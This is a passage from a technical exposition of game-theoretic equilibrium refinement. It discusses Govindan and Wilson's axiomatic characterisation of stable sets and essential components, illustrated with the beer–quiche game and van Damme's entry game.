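Player 1 stays out if the probability of C is between 1/3 and 2/3. If he enters by mistake and chooses U in a share $t$ of these mistakes, player 2 expects $3t$ from L, 2 from C and $3(1-t)$ from R. She is willing to mix L and C only if U's share of entries is 2/3. If $t$ is smaller, player 1 can raise U's share to 2/3 by occasionally choosing U, which he is willing to do when C has probability 1/3. If $t$ is larger, he can lower it to 2/3 by occasionally choosing D, which he is willing to do when C has probability 2/3. So for any small mistakes, there is an equilibrium near the set of equilibria in which player 1 stays out and player 2 mixes L and C. The equilibria in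 which she mixes C and R form another stable set, for which U's share must be 1/3. By Shapley's formula, the equilibria near the first set have index −1 and those near the second have index +1.

### Two players

Govindan and Wilson (2004) assume a weak form of invariance and a strong form of backward induction. The backward induction axiom requires that, for every way in which mistakes can become rare, a solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium that is the limit of play with those mistakes. They proved that, in every finite game, any solution satisfying both axioms contains a stable set in the 1986 sense.

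The beer–quiche game shows how their proof works if we start from the outcome in which both types of sender have quiche. Let $\tau$ be the strategy in which each type tosses a fair coin between beer and quiche. Since $\tau$ is a mixture of strategies the sender already has, invariance lets us add an initial stage in which he chooses whether to use it. Suppose he chooses $\tau$ by mistake with probability $\delta$ and makes any later mistake with probability at most $\delta^2$. Almost all unexpected beer then comes from $\tau$, so the receiver thinks the sender is strong with probability about 0.9 and doesn't fight. Only the strong type would ever choose beer deliberately, and that would make fighting even less attractive. The strong type therefore switches to beer and gets 3 instead of 2, which rules out the quiche outcome. Repeating the argument with other strategies for $\tau$ tests a solution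 against every direction in which players can make mistakes.

Strong backward induction is a lot to assume, because requiring a limit for every pattern of mistakes is already close to requiring stability. Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two-Player Games*, replaced it with the ordinary kind. They impose three conditions:

- All equilibria in a solution are admissible.
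- Each solution contains at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- If one embeds a game in a larger game with more strategies and more players, without changing the original players' feasible strategies and payoffs whatever the others do, the solutions of the larger game project to those of the original.

For two-player trees with generic payoffs, they proved that every solution is then a stable set in Mertens's sense.

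This result is so sharp because two-player games have two special properties: an equilibrium is admissible exactly when it is perfect, and stable sets are connected components of the set of perfect equilibria. In van Damme's game, the equilibria in which player 1 stays out form one component, but the admissible ones among them form two components, which are the stable sets above. Without the admissibility axiom, the other two conditions imply only that every solution contains a stable set.

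### Adding dominated strategies

For more than two players, Govindan and Wilson replace admissibility with an axiom about adding dominated strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens had considered such an axiom and dropped it, because it conflicts with admissibility. Suppose we add a strictly dominated row to the one-row game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (3,2) | (2,2) |
| **M** | (1,1) | (1,0) |

Now L weakly dominates R, so (T, L) is the only admissible equilibrium. If M instead gives player 2 a payoff of 0 from L and 1 from R, the only admissible equilibrium is (T, R). If adding a dominated row never changes the solutions, both enlarged games must have the same solutions as the one-row game, which is impossible if solutions must be admissible.

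One option is to give up admissibility. Govindan and Wilson's Axiom D requires that adding weakly dominated strategies to a game not change its solutions if the Nash equilibria stay the same. The positive-index solution satisfies this axiom because such additions do not change the index of any component.

The other way out is to restrict which strategies one may add. M is never a best reply, but player 2 takes it into account when she considers possible mistakes. If M gives her 1 against L and 0 against R, she has a reason to prefer L that she did not have in the one-row game. Axiom D* excludes such additions. In addition to the conditions in Axiom D, it requires a translation $f$ from profiles of the larger game $\bar G$ to profiles of the original game $G$. The translation must leave original profiles unchanged and preserve each player's ranking of his original strategies. Let $u_i$ and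 $\bar u_i$ be player $i$'s payoffs in the original and the larger game. For every profile $s$ of the larger game that is close to the original ones, and any two of his original strategies $x$ and $y$,

$$\bar u_i(x,s_{-i})\ge \bar u_i(y,s_{-i})\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u_i(x,f_{-i}(s))\ge u_i(y,f_{-i}(s)).$$

In the example, this holds only if M gives player 2 the same payoff against both columns. In two-player games generally, an added strategy must give the opponent the same payoffs as some existing strategy, pure or mixed, and may differ from it only by giving its owner less.

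### Adding players

Axiom I* requires the solutions of a game to be the projections of the solutions of any larger game in which the added players, whom Govindan and Wilson call outsiders, are irrelevant to the original players. The outsiders may care about what the original players do. They may also interfere with some of the original players' strategies, as long as each original player keeps strategies that nobody can interfere with and that together reproduce all his options in the original game.

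The outsiders may also have strategies that they don't use in any equilibrium among themselves, whatever the original players do. Under I*, an enlargement is irrelevant only if the original players' preferences translate correctly even when outsiders use these strategies with small probability. Axiom I requires correct translation only when outsiders don't use them at all. It is stronger because more games then count as irrelevant enlargements. Two unconnected games played side by side are a special case of both kinds of enlargement, so both axioms imply decomposition.

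The third axiom, B, requires each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium of every tree with perfect recall that has the given normal form.

### Removing the quiche outcome

If we treat the two types of sender as separate players, Weak and Strong, backward induction and ordinary invariance are no longer enough to exclude the quiche outcome. Weak and Strong make their mistakes independently, so the receiver may believe that Weak is far more likely than Strong to have beer by mistake. She then fights anyone who has beer, which sustains the quiche outcome.

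Govindan and Wilson remove it by giving Weak an extra option, W. If Weak chooses W, a coin toss determines the sender's breakfast, whether he is weak or strong. Weak gets a small $\varepsilon$ less from W than from tossing a coin over his own breakfast, so W is strictly dominated. W can override Strong's choice without affecting Weak's incentives, because Weak's payoff doesn't depend on what Strong does. The receiver can't distinguish W from both types mixing equally, so D* applies and the enlarged game must have the same solutions.

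We can describe the enlarged game by a tree in which Weak first chooses whether to have quiche, and chooses between W and beer only if he declines it. In the quiche outcome he gets 3 from quiche and at most 1 from beer.

1. If he declines quiche by mistake, W gives him the average of the payoffs from quiche and beer, minus $\varepsilon$. This is more than beer gives him, so he chooses W.
2. The receiver therefore sees beer almost only after W, when the sender is strong with probability 0.9, or after a mistake by Strong.
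3. In either case she prefers not to fight.
4. Strong then gets 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so he switches.

No quasi-perfect equilibrium of this tree has the quiche outcome. Axiom B therefore rules out that outcome as a solution of the enlarged game, and D* then rules it out for the original game.

This argument uses the fact that Weak and Strong never both move in the same play of the game. In other trees, an added strategy cannot override another player's choice so harmlessly, and the general proof needs outsiders as well. To illustrate, Govindan and Wilson add two players, whom we can call Ann and Bob:

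| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **X** | (3,0) | (0,1) |
| **Y** | (0,2) | (3,0) |

Ann chooses the row and Bob the column. Ann stays out only if Bob plays each column with probability at most 2/3, so Bob must be willing to mix. If Ann enters, he is willing to mix only if he thinks she is twice as likely to have chosen X as Y. Suppose that X makes Strong have beer and Y makes Weak have beer. After declining quiche, Weak can also choose a dominated option that he prefers to beer and that changes Ann's move to Y. Others then see almost all of Weak's mistakes as Y, and Bob must believe that X is twice as likely as Y. Beer is therefore at least twice as likely to result from Strong's choice as from Weak's. Since the sender is also nine times as likely to be strong, the receiver believes the odds that she faces a strong sender are at least 18 to 1.

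Backward induction requires only that some pattern of mistakes justify an equilibrium. The added players and strategies make this requirement stronger, because one can design them so that only a particular pattern of mistakes is consistent with their own equilibrium.

### The theorem for any number of players

Govindan and Wilson proved that stability satisfies B, D* and I*. They also proved that, in game trees with perfect recall and generic payoffs, if another concept satisfies the three axioms, each of its solutions contains a stable set. Since a connected set of equilibria has only one outcome in such trees, every outcome that the concept selects is the outcome of a stable set.

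The proof turns Mertens's equation into a game. Suppose a solution contains no stable set. Then some continuous rule assigns a different pattern of mistakes to each pattern of mistakes and the play it supports near the solution. The larger game adds two outsiders who each choose a pattern. The first chooses a pattern of mistakes for the original players and wants to match the second, whose best reply is the pattern the rule prescribes. Additional outsiders and dominated strategies ensure that the original players' mistakes follow the first outsider's choice. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium near the solution, the two outsiders would have to choose the same pattern, which the rule makes impossible. The solution therefore violates Axiom B in the larger game.

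None of the three axioms is redundant. Perfect equilibrium satisfies D* and I* but can violate backward induction. Without I*, a concept could select stable sets everywhere except in the entry game with a single three-way choice for player 1, where it could also select the component in which he stays out. Without D*, a similar exception is possible for the three-player beer–quiche game. Whether weaker versions of the axioms would be enough is still open.

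Stability also excludes some outcomes that other concepts based on trees allow. When player 1 in the entry game first decides whether to enter and then chooses between L and R, staying out is a sequentially stable outcome in Dilmé's sense, but it is not the outcome of any stable set. If he makes both decisions at once, staying out is no longer sequentially stable, so Dilmé's concept is not invariant to this change.

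### Essential components and payoff perturbations

Replacing D* and I* with the stronger axioms D and I leads to essential components, which are those with nonzero index. The rule that selects all of them satisfies B, D and I. In generic trees, every solution of any concept that satisfies these axioms is an essential component once duplicate strategies are removed.

Axiom D allows a much larger class of disturbances than D*, which explains the difference. Suppose player 1 plays the dominated row M by mistake with a small probability $\delta$, and M gives player 2 a payoff of $a$ if she plays L and $b$ if she plays R. Her gain from choosing L rather than R then changes by about $\delta(a-b)$. Under D, $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers, so mistakes can have the same effect as any small change in her payoffs. Under D*, $a$ and $b$ must be equal in this game, so mistakes don't affect her choice.

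In van Damme's game, this decides whether staying out is a solution. No pattern of mistakes with U and D makes both L and R better than C, because $3t$ and $3(1-t)$ cannot both exceed 2. But suppose player 2 gets slightly less from C than from L and R when player 1 stays out. If player 1 occasionally enters with U, L is better than C, and if he enters with D, R is better than C. She therefore never plays C, and player 1 enters. The same happens if player 1 mistakenly plays a dominated row that gives player 2 equal payoffs from L and R and less from C. Axiom D allows this row, but D* does not, because no mixture of the existing rows gives player 2 the same payoffs.

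Govindan and Wilson prefer stability to essentiality because they regard admissibility as fundamental, and an essential component can contain weakly dominated strategies. They also object that Axiom D treats games as equivalent even though players might form different beliefs in them after an unexpected move. Whether an outcome is reasonable often depends on such beliefs, as in the beer–quiche game. However, they concede that checking whether a set is stable is a "forbidding task". It requires constructing the whole graph of equilibria above the space of mistakes and studying its topology. Showing that a component has index 0 is often much easier, since it is enough to find one small change in payoffs that leaves no equilibrium nearby.

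### Where the positive-index solution disagrees

The table compares the three concepts in games from this and earlier sections.

| Game | Positive index | Essential components | Stable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | two pure equilibria | all three equilibria | all three equilibria |
| Battle of the Sexes with an outside payoff of 3/2 | two pure equilibria | also the component with Out | also a set with Out |
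| Entry game | entering, with payoffs (3,1) | the same | the same |
| Van Damme's game | (U, L) | the same | also two sets with Out |
| One-row game with the dominated row M | whole interval | whole interval | (T, L) only |

In regular games, stability and essentiality rule out no equilibria. Axiom B does not rule out the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, because that equilibrium uses every strategy and so leaves no unexpected moves to reason about.

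The positive-index solution satisfies B, D and therefore D*, but it violates I*. When two couples each play the Battle of the Sexes, it selects the joint equilibrium in which everyone mixes, but rejects the projection of that equilibrium in each game separately. So someone who accepts all three of Govindan and Wilson's axioms cannot accept the positive-index solution. Someone who rejects the mixed equilibrium for Myerson's reasons gets no support from the axioms.

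The two approaches are closer for components with positive index. As Govindan and colleagues point out, every component with nonzero index contains a stable set, and therefore also a proper equilibrium and a sequential equilibrium of every tree with the game's normal form. One could combine the approaches by selecting only the stable sets inside components of positive index. In the one-row game with row M, this would leave only (T, L). But the combined rule violates robustness, because a slight increase in player 2's payoff at (T, R) makes (T, R) the only equilibrium.

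The converse is false, as van Damme's game shows. The equilibrium (U, L) is strict and has index +1, so the component in which player 1 stays out has index 0, although it contains two stable sets. Klaus Ritzberger had conjectured that every stable set lies in a component of nonzero index, and Hillas and Kohlberg used this game to refute this. They think the index does not justify rejecting staying out. In their view, the component contains two well-behaved patterns of behaviour, and the index is 0 only because their contributions, +1 and −1, cancel.

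Van Damme thinks player 1 should enter. U followed by L is the only equilibrium after entry that gives him more than 2, so player 2 should infer from his entry that he has chosen U. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that player 1 may stay out because he is unsure whether player 2 would play L or C. If she plays L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3, he is indifferent between staying out and entering to play D, so his entry need not mean that he has chosen U.

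This is a good defence if the players know the payoffs exactly and only mistakes can disturb play. It is weaker if the payoffs are estimates, since staying out does not survive when the payoff from C is slightly lower. Pahl and Pimienta's chance move answers the objection that player 2's plan has no effect on her payoff once player 1 has stayed out. An economist who isn't sure of the payoffs therefore has a reason to prefer essential components, even if that means including some dominated strategies. This argument does not favour components with positive index over those with negative index, because both kinds survive small changes in payoffs.

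### Non-generic payoffs

Govindan and Wilson's 2004 theorem holds for every finite game, as does the theorem about positive-index components. But their 2012 and 2025 theorems, which replace strong backward induction with ordinary backward induction, apply only to trees with generic payoffs. These trees have non-generic normal forms, so the two theorems cover ties that come from sequential play, but not ties between payoffs at different end points, such as the one in the one-row game.

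With such ties, a stable set can even include equilibria that backward induction rules out. Govindan and Wilson give an example by Mertens in which the only backward-induction solution has player 1 end the game immediately, and both players get 0. The game's only stable set is an entire component of admissible equilibria with a continuum of outcomes. It includes the backward-induction equilibrium, as Axiom B requires.

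The 2025 proof for stable sets also depends on genericity, because it needs the graph of equilibria, after a suitable transformation, to have the same dimension as the space of mistakes. If the dimensions are equal, a set is stable exactly when Mertens's equation always has a solution, and the outsiders can turn any failure to have one into a violation of backward induction. In non-generic trees the dimensions typically differ, and stability requires more than solutions to the equation. Govindan and Wilson say that they do not yet understand what axiom would justify this extra requirement. Dropping it gives their metastable sets, which are the same as stable sets in generic trees but satisfy only a weaker form of decomposition. Govindan and Wilson suggest that the right concept for all games may lie between metastable and stable sets.

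The 2025 theorem also allows solutions larger than stable sets. A minimality axiom would remove the excess, but Govindan and Wilson reject it because it serves only to make solutions smaller and reflects nothing in the players' reasoning. They hope instead to define an equilibrium as a strategy profile together with the players' successive hypotheses about what happened if someone deviates, and to require solutions to be connected in that richer space. The technical problems are considerable, since it is unclear how many levels of hypotheses to allow or when two systems of hypotheses count as close. They are more optimistic about essential components, because the definition involves a fixed-point property directly and the problem of dimensions does not arise.
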